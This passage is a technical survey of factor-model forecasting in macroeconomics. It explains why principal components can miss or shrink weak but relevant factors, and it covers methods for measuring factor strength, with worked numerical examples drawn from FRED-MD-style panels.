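# Extracting target-relevant factors for forecasting: supervised estimation and principal components when factors are weak

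## Forecasting from many predictors through a few hidden factors

Factor forecasting is a statistical method for predicting one variable, the target, from many others, the predictors. It assumes that a few unobserved series, the factors, move many of the predictors at once, so a forecaster can estimate the factors and forecast from those. Economists use it mainly for inflation, output, employment and asset prices. The standard way to estimate the factors, principal component analysis, uses only the predictors. Supervised methods also use the target, because the factors that best explain the predictors may not be the ones that help forecast the target.

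US consumer price inflation is the classic example of forecasting from many predictors. Stock and Watson pioneered the use of large macroeconomic datasets in 1999, when they forecast inflation from 168 series. According to *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026), their best forecasts came from the first principal component of the indicators of real economic activity. Researchers now often take their predictors from FRED-MD, a free, monthly updated database that McCracken and Ng (2015) described in *FRED-MD*. The panel in *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), a study of trend inflation, is typical. It contains monthly indicators of output, jobs, housing, money, interest rates, prices and the stock market from February 1970 to December 2025. If N is the number of predictors and T is the number of time periods, this panel has N = 122 and T = 671.

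Much of that data may be of little use for a given forecast. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, looked at 2021, when monthly inflation averaged an annualized 6.93 percent. A simple time-series model estimated on the full sample predicted about 3.5 percent. The same model estimated only on 1973–1980, the years of the oil shocks, came far closer. One episode is weak evidence for discarding most of the sample, but a forecaster who did so would be left with 96 months of data for 122 predictors.

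### Why ordinary least squares breaks down

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared past errors. Regressing inflation on all 122 predictors this way works badly when there are more predictors than months, or only slightly fewer. With more predictors than months, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer one of them. With slightly fewer, the coefficients are unique but unreliable, because the regression has enough freedom to fit the noise.

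The damage has a simple formula. Let σ² be the variance of the part of the target that no predictor can explain. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the extra squared forecast error that comes from having to estimate the coefficients. In large samples it is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{N/T}{1-N/T} \;=\; \sigma^2\,\frac{N}{T-N}.$$

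With 122 predictors and 671 months of data, the extra error is 0.22σ², which is tolerable. With 240 months it is 1.03σ², so the squared error is about twice its minimum. With 130 months the extra error is about 15σ².

The same paper compares OLS with a forecast that ignores the predictors. OLS is more accurate only if N/T is smaller than the share of the target's variance that the predictors would explain if their true coefficients were known. For inflation, that share must exceed 18 percent with the full 671 months of data and 51 percent with 240 months. The formula assumes independent observations, which monthly economic data are not, so these figures are only a guide.

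Carrasco and Rossi (2016), in *In-sample Inference and Forecasting in Misspecified Factor Models*, add that economic predictors are highly correlated, which makes the OLS calculation imprecise. Factor models use this correlation, because if 122 series move together, a few factors may be enough to summarize them.

### The factor model in two equations

Stock and Watson (2002), in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, wrote the model as one equation for the predictors and one for the target:

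$$x_t = \Lambda F_t + e_t$$

$$y_{t+h} = \beta' F_t + \beta_w' w_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

In the first equation, $x_t$ is the list of all N predictors in month t, and $F_t$ is the list of the r factors in that month, with r small. The table $\Lambda$ has one row per predictor and one column per factor. Each entry is a loading, the coefficient that measures how strongly one predictor responds to one factor. The idiosyncratic component, $e_t$, is the part of each predictor that the factors do not explain. Stock and Watson let it be correlated over time and weakly correlated across series, since two measures of the money supply, for example, will share movements unrelated to the wider economy.

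In the second equation, $y_{t+h}$ is the target h months ahead, $\beta$ holds the coefficients on the factors, and $\varepsilon_{t+h}$ is the forecast error. The optional $w_t$ contains observed variables that enter the equation directly, usually recent values of the target, with coefficients $\beta_w$. The forecaster now has to estimate one coefficient per factor and a few more for $w_t$, instead of 122.

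In the latest month, $T$, someone who knew the true factors and coefficients would forecast $\beta' F_T + \beta_w' w_T$. Kelly and Pruitt (2011), in *The Three-Pass Regression Filter*, call this the infeasible best forecast. It is infeasible because nobody observes the factors, and best because it differs from the outcome only by $\varepsilon_{T+h}$. It can still be inaccurate if $\varepsilon$ is large, but it serves as a benchmark for methods that have to estimate the factors.

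The data do not fully determine the factors. Doubling a factor and halving its loadings leaves every predictor unchanged, and so does replacing two factors with two different mixtures of them and adjusting the loadings to match. This does not affect the forecasts, because the regression coefficients adjust to compensate.

### Principal component regression

Principal component analysis standardizes each predictor to mean zero and variance one, then forms weighted averages of the predictors. The first principal component is the weighted average with the largest variance, holding the sum of squared weights fixed. Series that move together reinforce one another in such an average, while unrelated movements tend to cancel, so these weights pick out the direction in which the panel has the most common variation. The second component has the largest variance among the averages that are uncorrelated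 with the first, and so on. The weights are the leading eigenvectors of the predictors' covariance matrix. The same calculation finds the factors and loadings that minimize the sum of squared differences between $x_t$ and $\Lambda F_t$.

Averaging many predictors can reveal a hidden factor because their independent noise largely cancels. Suppose one factor with variance one drives all 122 predictors, each with a loading of 0.5 and independent noise of variance 0.75. The factor then accounts for a quarter of each predictor's variance. In the plain average of the 122 series, the factor contributes a variance of 0.25 and the noise only 0.75/122, or about 0.006, so the factor accounts for about 98% of the average's variance.

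Principal component regression (PCR) puts these components into the second equation. Stock and Watson's companion article of 2002, *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, sets out the procedure:

1. Remove trends by taking logarithms and month-to-month changes where needed, drop extreme outliers, and standardize each series.
2. Compute the first few principal components of all the predictors, using only data available on the forecast date.
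3. Regress the target on the components h months earlier, together with recent values of the target.
4. Put the latest values of the components into the fitted regression.
5. Next month, do it all again.

In step 3, the last usable observation for a 12-month forecast made in January 1970 pairs the components of January 1969 with the outcome of January 1970.

Stock and Watson tested this approach on 215 monthly series, simulating forecasts from 1970 to 1998. For consumer prices 12 months ahead, one component plus past inflation had a mean squared error 36 percent below that of the benchmark, a regression on past inflation alone. A Phillips curve, which forecasts inflation from unemployment, reduced the error by 18 percent. The choice of one component benefited from hindsight; when a statistical criterion picked the number using only the data available at each date, the reduction was 29 percent.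 With one component and no past inflation, the error was 60 percent larger than the benchmark's.

### Consistency and rate of convergence

An estimator is consistent if, as the data grow, the probability that its error exceeds any fixed positive tolerance goes to zero. The rate of convergence is how fast the error shrinks. Many familiar estimators, such as the sample mean, have errors that shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times the data.

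If the loadings were known, a forecaster could estimate the factor in a given month by comparing predictors, and more predictors would average away more noise. In the example above, the typical error in the estimated factor is 0.16 with 122 series and 0.08 with 488. If instead the factors were known, the forecaster could estimate each loading with a regression over time, and more months would make the estimate more precise. Neither is known, so both the number of predictors N and the number of months T have to grow. Stock and Watson proved that the principal components are then consistent for the factors, up to sign, and that the PCR forecast converges to the infeasible best forecast. Their proof does not restrict how fast N grows relative to T.

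Their simulations give some idea of how many predictors and months are enough. A score of 1 means that a forecast perfectly matches one made from the true factors. With five factors, 250 predictors and 100 months, PCR scored 0.96. With 50 predictors and 25 months, it scored 0.65 when there were five factors and 0.90 when there were two.

### Strong and weak factors

These theorems rest on an assumption about the loadings. Take a factor with variance one, square its loading on every predictor and add up the squares:

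$$S_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_{ik}^2,$$

where $\lambda_{ik}$ is the loading of predictor i on factor k. A factor is strong, or pervasive, if this sum grows in proportion to N as the panel expands. It is weak if the sum grows more slowly than N, and extremely weak if the sum stays bounded. With several factors the loadings can overlap, and Giglio, Xiu and Zhang, in *Prediction When Factors are Weak*, therefore measure strength by the eigenvalues of $\Lambda'\Lambda$, which play the same role.

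Stock and Watson assumed that every factor is strong. A strong factor need not affect every series, as long as the number it affects grows in proportion to N, the number of predictors. In one of their simulations, a quarter of the 333 predictors were unrelated to the factors, and the forecasts were as good as those from 250 predictors that were all related to them.

A factor can be weak because it affects few predictors. Suppose the factor in the example has its loading of 0.5 on only 11 of the 122 series, and on 22 when the panel grows to 488. The sum of squared loadings is then 2.75 instead of 30.5, and it doubles when N quadruples. In the plain average of all 122 series, noise now has about four times the variance of the factor. Averaging only the 11 affected series reduces that ratio to about a quarter. The factor is strong in this subset, and the size of such a subset is written N0 in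 the literature.

A factor can also be weak because the predictors are noisy. Once the predictors are standardized, the squared loading on a single factor equals the share of the predictor's variance that the factor explains, so a large idiosyncratic variance means a small loading. A factor that reaches all 122 series with a loading of 0.15 has nearly the same sum of squared loadings as the one that reaches 11 with a loading of 0.5, but it doesn't stand out in any small group of series. Real panels contain a good deal of noise. McCracken and Ng extracted eight factors from the 134 series then in FRED-MD and found 22 series, including business loans and medical care prices, in which the idiosyncratic component made up 90 percent of the variation.

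Credit spreads, the gaps between the interest rates on riskier and safer bonds, are a standard example of a signal that few series share. Hounyo and Li (2026), in *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak*, point out that corporate bond spreads and the term spread, the gap between long and short rates, move with only a few interest-rate and credit series but are among the most reliable predictors of output growth and recessions. The strength of such a factor depends on which series the panel includes as well as on the economy. FRED-MD, for example, includes enough interest-rate series that term spreads dominate its second factor.

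### Strength is not relevance

A factor's strength describes how it relates to the predictors, while its relevance describes how it relates to the target. A factor is relevant if its coefficient in $\beta$ is not zero. People often confuse the two properties because the leading components summarize the predictors well, so it seems natural that they would also forecast the target well.

The first factor in FRED-MD, which follows industrial production and employment, explains 16 percent of the variation in the whole panel, more than twice as much as any other factor. McCracken and Ng found that it helped forecast consumer prices at some horizons over the longer period from 1970, but gave no useful help after 1990, even though it remained strong. Relevance also depends on the target, as the same factor still mostly helped forecast production and employment after 1990.

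| | Relevant to the target | Irrelevant to the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong in the predictors** | The real-activity factor, for inflation in 1970–1998 | The real-activity factor, for inflation after 1990 |
| **Weak in the predictors** | A credit-spread factor, for output growth | A factor that a few exchange rates share, for a target unrelated to them |

Principal components rank factors by the variance they explain, so the variable being forecast has no influence on their order. In Stock and Watson's forecasts of industrial production, the first component alone cut the 12-month mean squared error by only 6 percent relative to a regression on past production, while the first two together cut it by 38 percent. The second component, which reflected interest-rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilization, explained less of the panel's variance than the first but improved the forecast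 more.

In that case the useful component ranked second, so a forecaster who kept two would have included it. Keeping a strong but irrelevant factor adds one unnecessary coefficient, and losing a weak and irrelevant one does no harm. Losing a weak but relevant factor is the serious mistake, and whether principal components miss it depends on how weak it is.

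## When principal components lose a factor

Principal components find a factor that moves many predictors because it gives some combination of them a large variance. Noise can also do this, because hundreds of predictors can be combined in so many ways that some combinations will fit the noise by chance. Principal components lose the factor when the best fit to the noise has about as much variance as the factor produces.

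### Measuring the factor against the noise

Arrange the data in a matrix $X$ with one row per predictor and one column per month, so that the factor model becomes

$$X = \Lambda F' + e,$$

where $F$ has one row per month. The first principal component uses the weights $w$, with squares summing to one, that make $\sum_t (w'x_t)^2$ as large as possible. Consider how large this sum could be if the data were all factor, and how large if they were all noise.

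Suppose there is one factor with variance one and no noise. Among weights of unit length, those proportional to the loadings give the weighted sum of the predictors its largest variance, which is λ, the sum of squared loadings. Over T months, the squares of this weighted sum add up to about Tλ. With several factors, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Lambda'\Lambda$, which measures the strength of the weakest factor, the one principal components are most likely to miss.

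Suppose the predictors are pure noise, independent and with variance one. Weights fixed in advance would give a total of about T. But principal components chooses its weights after seeing the data, and they could, for example, match the noise of a single month. The squares of that month's N noise terms add up to about N, so that month would contribute about N to the total and the other months about T. Weights that compromise between several months give a somewhat larger total. The maximum is about $(\sqrt{N}+\sqrt{T})^2$, which is never more than twice N + T, by a theorem of Geman's that Onatski (2007) uses in *Asymptotics of the principal components estimator of large factor models*.

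Principal components can therefore separate the factors from the noise if N + T is small next to Tλ. Giglio and colleagues write the condition as

$$\frac{N+T}{T\lambda} \;=\; \frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{N}{T\lambda} \;\longrightarrow\; 0.$$

The term 1/λ goes to zero whenever λ, the sum of squared loadings, grows without limit, however slowly, so it is a problem only for extremely weak factors. For every other factor, whether principal components recover it depends on the ratio N/(Tλ). (If the noise has variance σ², both terms are multiplied by σ².) Each extra month lowers this ratio and makes the factor easier to recover. Adding a predictor that does not respond to the factor makes recovery harder, because it raises N without changing λ.

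For the earlier factor that moves 11 of 122 predictors, λ is 2.75. The ratio is 0.07 with 671 months of data and 0.46 with only the 96 months from 1973 to 1980.

### Strong and moderately weak factors

If every factor is strong, λ grows in proportion to N, so the ratio shrinks like 1/T and doesn't depend on the number of predictors. Most of the classical theory covers this case, and Bai and Ng (2021) summarize its main results in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*. Bai and Ng (2002) showed that the typical error in the estimated factors shrinks at least as fast as the larger of $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/\sqrt{T}$. Bai (2003) showed that the error in any one month is approximately normal, with a standard deviation that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

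Bai and Ng then let λ grow like $N^{\alpha}$, where α lies between 0 and 1. A strong factor has α = 1 and an extremely weak one has α = 0. The factor that moves 11 of 122 predictors has α = 1/2, since its sum of squared loadings doubles when N quadruples. Bai and Ng proved that the average squared error of the estimated factors is of the order

$$\frac{1}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{N^{1-\alpha}}{T}\right)^2.$$

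The first term is the noise that remains after averaging across the predictors. The second is the square of N/(Tλ), with λ replaced by $N^{\alpha}$. If N and T grow in proportion, both terms go to zero for any α above zero. If N grows like T², as in a panel with thousands of series and a short history, the second term goes to zero only when α is above 1/2.

A forecast depends on the factor estimate for the latest month, which can be poor even when the average error is small. Bai and Ng needed α above 1/3 for the estimate in a single month to be consistent, and above 1/2 for it to be approximately normal. Choi and Yuan (2024), in *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors*, showed that these limits came largely from the method of proof. Earlier proofs allowed for a worst case in which the noise in one predictor and the error in the estimated factors reinforce each other. Choi and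 Yuan ruled this out by showing that the components barely change when one predictor's noise is removed. When N and T are comparable and the noise is independent over time, the factor estimates are consistent and approximately normal for any α above zero. When the noise is correlated over time, consistency needs α above 1/4 and normality needs α above 1/3.

These exponents are easier to judge as numbers of predictors. Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Can Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Factor Loadings?*, define a factor's strength by how many predictors it moves. In a panel of 122, an α of 1/2 corresponds to about 11 predictors, 1/3 to five and 1/4 to three. A theorem about limits gives a forecaster little assurance about a factor that moves only three series. Wei and Zhang consider only factors with α above 1/2, partly because they argue that weaker ones do not matter for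 fluctuations in the whole economy. That argument is less convincing for forecasting, as the example of credit spreads shows.

Even a consistently estimated factor contains some noise, which biases its coefficient in the forecasting regression. Jiang, Uematsu and Yamagata (2024), in *Bias Correction in Factor-Augmented Regression Models with Weak Factors*, found that this bias can be comparable to the coefficient's sampling error unless $\sqrt{T}/N^{\alpha}$ is small, which is the more lenient of the conditions they derive. With 671 months and 122 predictors, this ratio is 0.2 for a strong factor and 2.3 for one with α = 1/2. The forecast may still be good, but a standard error that ignores the bias will be misleading.

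### A forecast of the right shape and the wrong size

All these results require N/(Tλ) to go to zero. Wang and Fan study the borderline case, where the ratio converges to a positive number, and find bias in both the components' variances and their weights. Giglio and colleagues let the ratio grow without limit, in which case principal components generally fail.

They show what goes wrong with a simple example. One factor with variance one moves N0 of the N predictors and leaves the rest alone. The target h months ahead is exactly β times the factor, so someone who knew the factor would forecast perfectly. As the data grow, N/(N0·T) approaches a constant δ. If the noise has the same variance in every month and is independent over time, the estimated factor series is right in the limit. The forecast, however, converges to only

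$$\frac{1}{1+\delta}$$

of the infeasible best forecast.

A correct factor can still give a wrong forecast. Suppose a factor moves 100 of 2,000 predictors, and we have 60 months of data. Each affected predictor has a loading of one, and all noise has variance one. Then δ = 2,000/(100 × 60) = 1/3.

1. Multiply the predictors' values in one month by their values in another and add up across all 2,000. The factor contributes 100 times the product of its values in the two months. The noise contributes almost nothing, because independent noise cancels, unless the two months are the same, in which case it adds about 2,000.
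2. The noise therefore adds the same 2,000 to every month. It favors no pattern over time, so the strongest pattern is still the factor's, and the estimated factor series is right.
3. Up to scale, the weight on each predictor is the sum over the 60 months of the factor times that predictor. These weights contain noise too. Noise makes up about a quarter of their squared length, most of it spread over the 1,900 predictors that the factor does not move.
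4. In any of the 60 months, the weighted sum of the predictors is about 8,000 times the factor. The true signal supplies 6,000. The other 2,000 comes from the month's own noise, which went into the weights and now multiplies itself.
5. In the latest month, whose data did not go into the weights, the noise is new and cancels. The weighted sum is only 6,000 times the factor.
6. The regression has learned a coefficient suited to 8,000, and the forecaster applies it to 6,000. The forecast is 75 percent of its proper size.

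With only the 100 affected predictors, the same calculation gives 6,000 out of 6,100, or about 98 percent, so the 1,900 irrelevant predictors cause nearly all of the loss.

A forecast that is 25 percent too small adds relatively little squared error, because the increase is the square of the shortfall. The table shows the effect of shrinkage alone for a panel of 2,000 predictors with unit loadings and unit noise.

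| Predictors the factor moves | Months | δ | Forecast as a share of its proper size | Share of predictable variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 0.07 | 94% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 240 | 0.08 | 92% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 60 | 0.33 | 75% | 6% |
| 20 | 240 | 0.42 | 71% | 9% |
| 20 | 60 | 1.67 | 38% | 39% |

A slightly weak factor does little harm, but losses grow quickly as the factor weakens further. Using the target does not by itself prevent these losses, because partial least squares, which weights predictors by their covariance with the target, shrinks by the same 1/(1+δ) in this example.

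It also follows that adding predictors can make a forecast worse. Boivin and Ng (2005) compared factors from fewer series with factors from all 147 in their panel, and found that weighting the series by their properties improved forecasts. Onatski credits them with showing in practice that more data are not always better. Giglio and colleagues simulated three targets, each driven by its own past and its own factor. Two of the factors were strong. With 60 months of data, they enlarged the panel from 200 predictors to 2,000 but kept the number substantially exposed to the third factor at about 100. Principal components forecast the first two targets slightly better in the larger panel. For the third target, the mean squared distance from the infeasible best forecast rose from 0.21 to 0.72.

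### When the noise changes over time

The estimated factor was right in the example because the noise added the same amount to every month. Economic data are rarely so regular. In general, as Giglio and colleagues show, the estimated factor converges to the leading eigenvector of

$$M = \frac{FF'}{T} + \delta V,$$

where $V$ is a table with one row and one column per month. Its diagonal holds the noise variance in each month, and its other entries hold the covariance of the noise between months. If the variance is constant and there is no such covariance, $V$ changes nothing about the direction. Otherwise, the component mixes the factor with the pattern of the noise.

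Moderate changes in the noise variance distort the component moderately. If δ is still 1/3 and the noise variance is 0.5 in half of the months and 1.5 in the other half, with the factor equally active in both, the formula implies that the component overstates the factor in the noisy months by about 39 percent relative to the calm ones. Its correlation with the true factor is still about 0.99.

One very bad month can do far more damage. Suppose the noise variance is 1 in 59 months and 5 in a month of turmoil. The noise in that month has a sum of squares of about 10,000, compared with only 8,000 for the factor pattern, noise included. The first component becomes mostly an indicator for that month, and a forecaster who keeps only one component loses the factor. Trimming outliers from individual series may not help, because this can happen when all 2,000 series are somewhat noisier than usual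 at the same time, even if none is extreme.

### Fixed weights or the full sample

Two common ways of turning components into a forecast can give different answers when factors are weak. The fixed-weight forecast, which the arithmetic above describes, estimates the weights using the predictors only up to month T − h, the last month with a known outcome, and then applies those weights to the latest data. Stock and Watson's procedure instead computes the components from all the data up to month T and takes the latest value of the factor directly from them.

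The full-sample forecast uses h more months of data. It also avoids the shrinkage when the noise is uniform, because the latest month's noise now enters the weights as every other month's does. The component is about 8,000 times the factor in every month, including the last, so the coefficient estimated on earlier months also applies to the last one. If the estimated factors are consistent, so is the forecast, which is not true of the fixed-weight version.

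The full-sample forecast can do badly when the latest month is unusual. Giglio and colleagues consider a panel with no factors and an unforecastable target, so the right forecast is zero. The forecaster still keeps one component, and the noise variance is higher in the latest month than in earlier months. As N grows faster than T, the fixed-weight forecast goes to zero, while the variance of the full-sample forecast goes to infinity.

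The component is large in the latest month and close to zero in all earlier months. The regression estimates the slope from those tiny earlier values, so the slope is large and erratic, and the forecaster then multiplies it by the large latest value. With 2,000 predictors, 60 months and a noise variance of 1.5 instead of 1 in the last month, a rough calculation gives a forecast standard deviation more than twice that of the target.

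Giglio and colleagues prefer fixed weights because macroeconomic data are uneven over time and the number of factors is hard to determine. In their one-factor example with uniform noise, fixed weights also limit the error, because the forecast lies between zero and the best forecast. At worst, it does no better than ignoring the predictors. The full-sample forecast has no such limit. It makes sense to compute both, and to distrust the full-sample forecast if the two are far apart in a volatile month.

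### Extremely weak factors

For an extremely weak factor, the term 1/λ does not vanish as the panel grows. Even a forecaster who knew the loadings could not recover such a factor from one month's data, because the best average of the affected predictors has noise with variance σ²/λ, compared with a variance of one for the factor. For the factor that moves 11 predictors, this ratio is about a quarter, as given earlier, and it stays there if new predictors are added that the factor does not move.

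In practice the loadings are unknown too, and here Onatski has exact formulas. Let N/T approach a constant c, and let the noise be normal and independent with variance σ². If λ is above $\sigma^2\sqrt{c}$, the squared correlation between the estimated and true factor approaches

$$\frac{\lambda^2 - c\,\sigma^4}{\lambda(\lambda+\sigma^2)}.$$

If λ is at or below that threshold, the correlation approaches zero and the estimate points in a random direction. With 2,000 predictors, 60 months and noise of variance one, the threshold is 5.8, so principal components cannot recover a factor with unit loadings on only five predictors. The squared correlation is 0.06 for a factor with unit loadings on six predictors, 0.61 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

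A forecaster can't detect the problem from a large first component alone, because in a panel of this size made of pure noise, Geman's formula gives the first component about 46 times the variance of a single predictor.

Onatski's formulas allow for sampling error that the simple 1/(1+δ) leaves out, so they can be used to check the example with 100 affected predictors. They put the forecast at 74 percent of its proper size with all 2,000 predictors and 97 percent with the 100 affected ones, compared with 75 and 98 percent under the simple formula. His simulations suggest that the formulas work in small samples. With 40 predictors and 20 periods, he drew regions meant to contain 95 percent of the estimates for a pair of loadings. The regions based on his formulas contained at least 84 percent in every case, while those based on strong-factor theory contained as little as 47 percent. The published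 version, Onatski (2012), allows noise that is correlated across predictors and over time, and again finds principal components inconsistent.

Statisticians had reached similar conclusions using Johnstone's spiked covariance model, in which a few eigenvalues of the predictors' covariance matrix stand above the rest but remain bounded. A factor model with independent normal factors and noise of equal variance σ² fits this description, with a spike of height λ + σ² for each factor. Johnstone and Lu, and separately Paul, showed that the leading components are inconsistent unless T grows faster than N. Requiring N/(Tλ) to vanish gives the same condition, because λ is bounded. Wang and Fan extended the model to growing spikes in samples where T grows much more slowly than N. According to *How well can we learn large factor models without assuming strong factors?* (2019), the inconsistency of the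 leading components was one of the main reasons statisticians developed sparse principal components, which assume that most loadings are zero.

*Weak Factor Analysis via Temporally Weighted PCA* (Lyu and Yuan, 2026) shows that reweighted principal components, which exploit the persistence of factors over time, can be consistent under suitable conditions even when the squared loadings sum to almost zero. Giglio and colleagues' claim that no procedure can tell extremely weak factors from noise is therefore too strong in general, though it holds without persistence or some other outside information.

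### A relevant factor ranked too low

Principal components can also fail when data are plentiful and no factor is weak. Suppose one factor moves all 122 predictors with loadings of 0.6, and a second, unrelated factor moves them all with loadings of 0.3, half of them positive and half negative. Both factors are strong. With 671 months of data, the second has a ratio of about 0.01, allowing for the noise variance, so principal components estimate it well but rank it second. If the target depends only on the second factor and the forecaster keeps one component, the forecast captures none of the predictable variation in the target.

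When a factor is lost because its component ranks too low by variance to be kept, keeping another component solves the problem. More data will not help, because the ranking stays the same however large the panel. When a factor is lost in noise, no single component contains it cleanly, so adding the next one or two recovers little, but more months or fewer irrelevant predictors would help.

A simulation by Giglio and colleagues shows both failures. Three factors drive the predictors, and the target depends on its own past value and the third factor. The score is again the mean squared distance from the infeasible best forecast, and a forecast that misses the third factor scores about 1. Both panels have 60 months of data and about 100 predictors substantially exposed to the third factor.

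| Components kept | 200 predictors | 2,000 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

In the smaller panel, adding the third component reduces the error from 1.08 to 0.15. Adding a fourth and fifth raises it very little, so a forecaster who suspects a ranking problem can reasonably keep a few more components than seem necessary. In the larger panel, the third component reduces the error much less, and the next two hardly change it.

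The difference arises because the simulation's noise variance is uneven over time, so some patterns across the months contain much more noise than others. With 200 predictors, the third factor contributes a sum of squares of about 6,100, while the noise contributes on average at most about 1,350 to any pattern. With 2,000 predictors, the factor contributes about 7,100, but the noise contributes between 1,500 and 13,500 depending on the pattern, so several noise patterns are larger than the factor. Doubling the sample to 120 months raises the factor's contribution to about 14,300, just above the top of that range, and the error with three components falls from 0.69 to 0.27.

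## Checking a dataset for weak factors

Whether principal components miss a factor depends on its loadings, which are unobserved. A forecaster has to estimate them, or at least how many predictors the factor affects.

### Counting the series a factor moves

*Measurement of factor strength* (Bailey, Kapetanios and Pesaran, 2021) bases a factor's strength α on the number of predictors, D, that have a nonzero loading on it. If there are N predictors in total, then $D = N^{\alpha}$, so a factor that affects 11 of 122 predictors has a strength of about 0.5.

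When the factor is an observed series, such as the return on the stock market, the estimate takes three steps:

1. Regress each predictor on the factor and compute the t-statistic of the slope, which is the slope divided by its standard error.
2. Count the predictors whose t-statistic, ignoring its sign, exceeds the cutoff

$$c = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{p}{2N^{\delta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Bailey and colleagues mostly use p = 0.10 and δ = 1/4.

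3. Call the count $\hat D$ and compute

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\ln \hat D}{\ln N}.$$

The cutoff rises with N because more regressions produce more false alarms. With 122 predictors it is 2.17, and about 3 percent of unaffected predictors exceed it by chance. For the factor that moves 11 series, the expected count is about 14 instead of 11, so the estimated strength is 0.55 instead of 0.50. A series unrelated to any predictor still produces about four false alarms, which gives an estimated strength of 0.27. The measure works well for strong factors and badly for the weakest, and Bailey and colleagues prove its accuracy only for strengths above 1/2.

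One study estimated the strength of 146 factors that finance researchers have proposed to explain stock returns, using about 440 stocks from the S&P 500 in ten-year windows ending between 1989 and 2017. Only the market return was strong throughout, with an average strength of 0.99. The next strongest, a factor related to company debt, averaged 0.83, and the well-known size factor never rose above 0.90. These factors are weak because they leave a substantial share of stocks unaffected, but many are not very weak. A factor with a strength of 0.80 affects about 130 of the 440 stocks. Strength also changed over time. Many of the factors averaged around 0.80 in the first and last decades and around 0.91 between 1999 and 2009, so a single estimate for the full sample can hide these changes.

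A count of significant loadings ignores their size, which can matter as much as their number. The factor from earlier that reaches all 122 series with a loading of 0.15 is an example. With 671 months of data, its t-statistics average about 3.9, so about 117 series pass the cutoff and the estimated strength is 0.99. But it has the same sum of squared loadings as the factor with strength 0.5, and is about as hard to estimate with principal components.

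It makes sense to compute the sum of squared loadings alongside the count, because a factor's loadings may simply be small. Bailey and colleagues defend counting because, they argue, loadings that shrink as a panel grows make little empirical sense. That is a reasonable objection to a theory about growing panels, but a forecaster has only one panel. *Factor Strength Estimation in Vector and Matrix Time Series Factor Models* (2024) gives an example from New York taxi pick-ups, where one factor loaded on fewer places than another but had the higher estimated strength.

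### Why scree plots and factor counts miss weak factors

A scree plot shows the variances of the principal components, which are the eigenvalues of the predictors' covariance matrix, from largest to smallest. The usual advice is to keep the components before a sharp drop. This works if every factor is strong, because the factors' eigenvalues are then far larger than those of the noise.

*Factor Models with Local Factors* (Freyaldenhoven, 2021) studies local factors, which move only a subset of the series. Their eigenvalues fall between those of the strong factors and those of the noise, so a plot of the eigenvalues declines gradually, with no obvious cutoff for the number of factors. Macroeconomic panels usually show this pattern.

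Suppose one factor has a loading of 0.5 on all 122 predictors, and a local factor has a mix of 0.5 and −0.5 loadings on 11 of them. The table below shows the approximate eigenvalues with 671 months of data. The last column shows a statistic that Freyaldenhoven proposes instead of the eigenvalues, computed here ignoring estimation error in the factors' loadings.

| Component | Eigenvalue | Freyaldenhoven's statistic |
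|---|---|---|
| Strong factor | 31 | 7.6 |
| Local factor | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Largest noise component | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The largest drop in the eigenvalues comes after the first, so a forecaster reading the plot would keep one factor. Ahn and Horenstein's popular method, which uses the largest ratio between neighboring eigenvalues, would also keep one. Bai and Ng's 2002 criterion keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds a cutoff. Here the cutoff is about 3.5 if the forecaster allows for up to eight factors, so chance largely determines whether the criterion keeps the local factor.

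Freyaldenhoven's statistic also uses the loadings. It multiplies each eigenvalue by a measure of how concentrated the component is on its largest loadings. Because the eigenvalue equals the sum of the squared estimated loadings, the recommended version simplifies to

$$N \times \left(\text{average of the } z \text{ largest squared loadings}\right)^2,$$

where z is a little below $\sqrt{N}$, or 10 in this panel. A factor scores highly if it moves at least about ten series appreciably, whether or not it moves the other 112. The estimated number of factors is the point at which the ratio between neighboring values is largest, which here is two. Freyaldenhoven calls the factors that pass "relevant", but the word there refers only to how many series they move and has nothing to do with a forecast target.

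In a panel of 94 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2014, the standard methods gave different estimates of the number of factors. Ahn and Horenstein's method gave one, a method by Onatski gave three, and Bai and Ng's gave eight. Freyaldenhoven's method gave six, of which the third, fifth and sixth were concentrated on relatively few series.

Simulations give reason to be cautious about the estimate of six factors. In a simulated panel of 300 series and 500 periods with six true factors, the smallest affecting about 31 series, Freyaldenhoven's ratio method estimated 5.6 factors on average, while the eigenvalue ratio always gave one. With 150 series and 500 periods, which is closer to a typical monthly panel, Freyaldenhoven's method averaged only 3.8 and gave the correct number 24 percent of the time. Wei and Zhang simulated three correlated factors with 200 series and 200 periods. Freyaldenhoven's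 method usually gave one factor, while Bai and Ng's criterion was nearly always right. Because the methods tend to agree when all factors are strong, a forecaster can learn more from disagreement among several of them than from any single one.

### Hidden factors come mixed together

Counting significant loadings is harder when the forecaster also has to estimate the factors, because different mixtures of the factors fit the data equally well but differ in which loadings are zero.

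Suppose a growth factor has a loading of 0.5 on all 122 series and a credit factor has a loading of 0.5 on 11 of them. Principal components must have orthogonal loadings, meaning that the products of two components' loadings sum to zero across the series. The true loadings are not orthogonal, because the 11 credit series respond positively to both factors. The second component's loadings are therefore the credit loadings minus about 9 percent of the growth loadings. As a result, the 111 series unrelated to credit appear to have loadings of about −0.045 on the second component.

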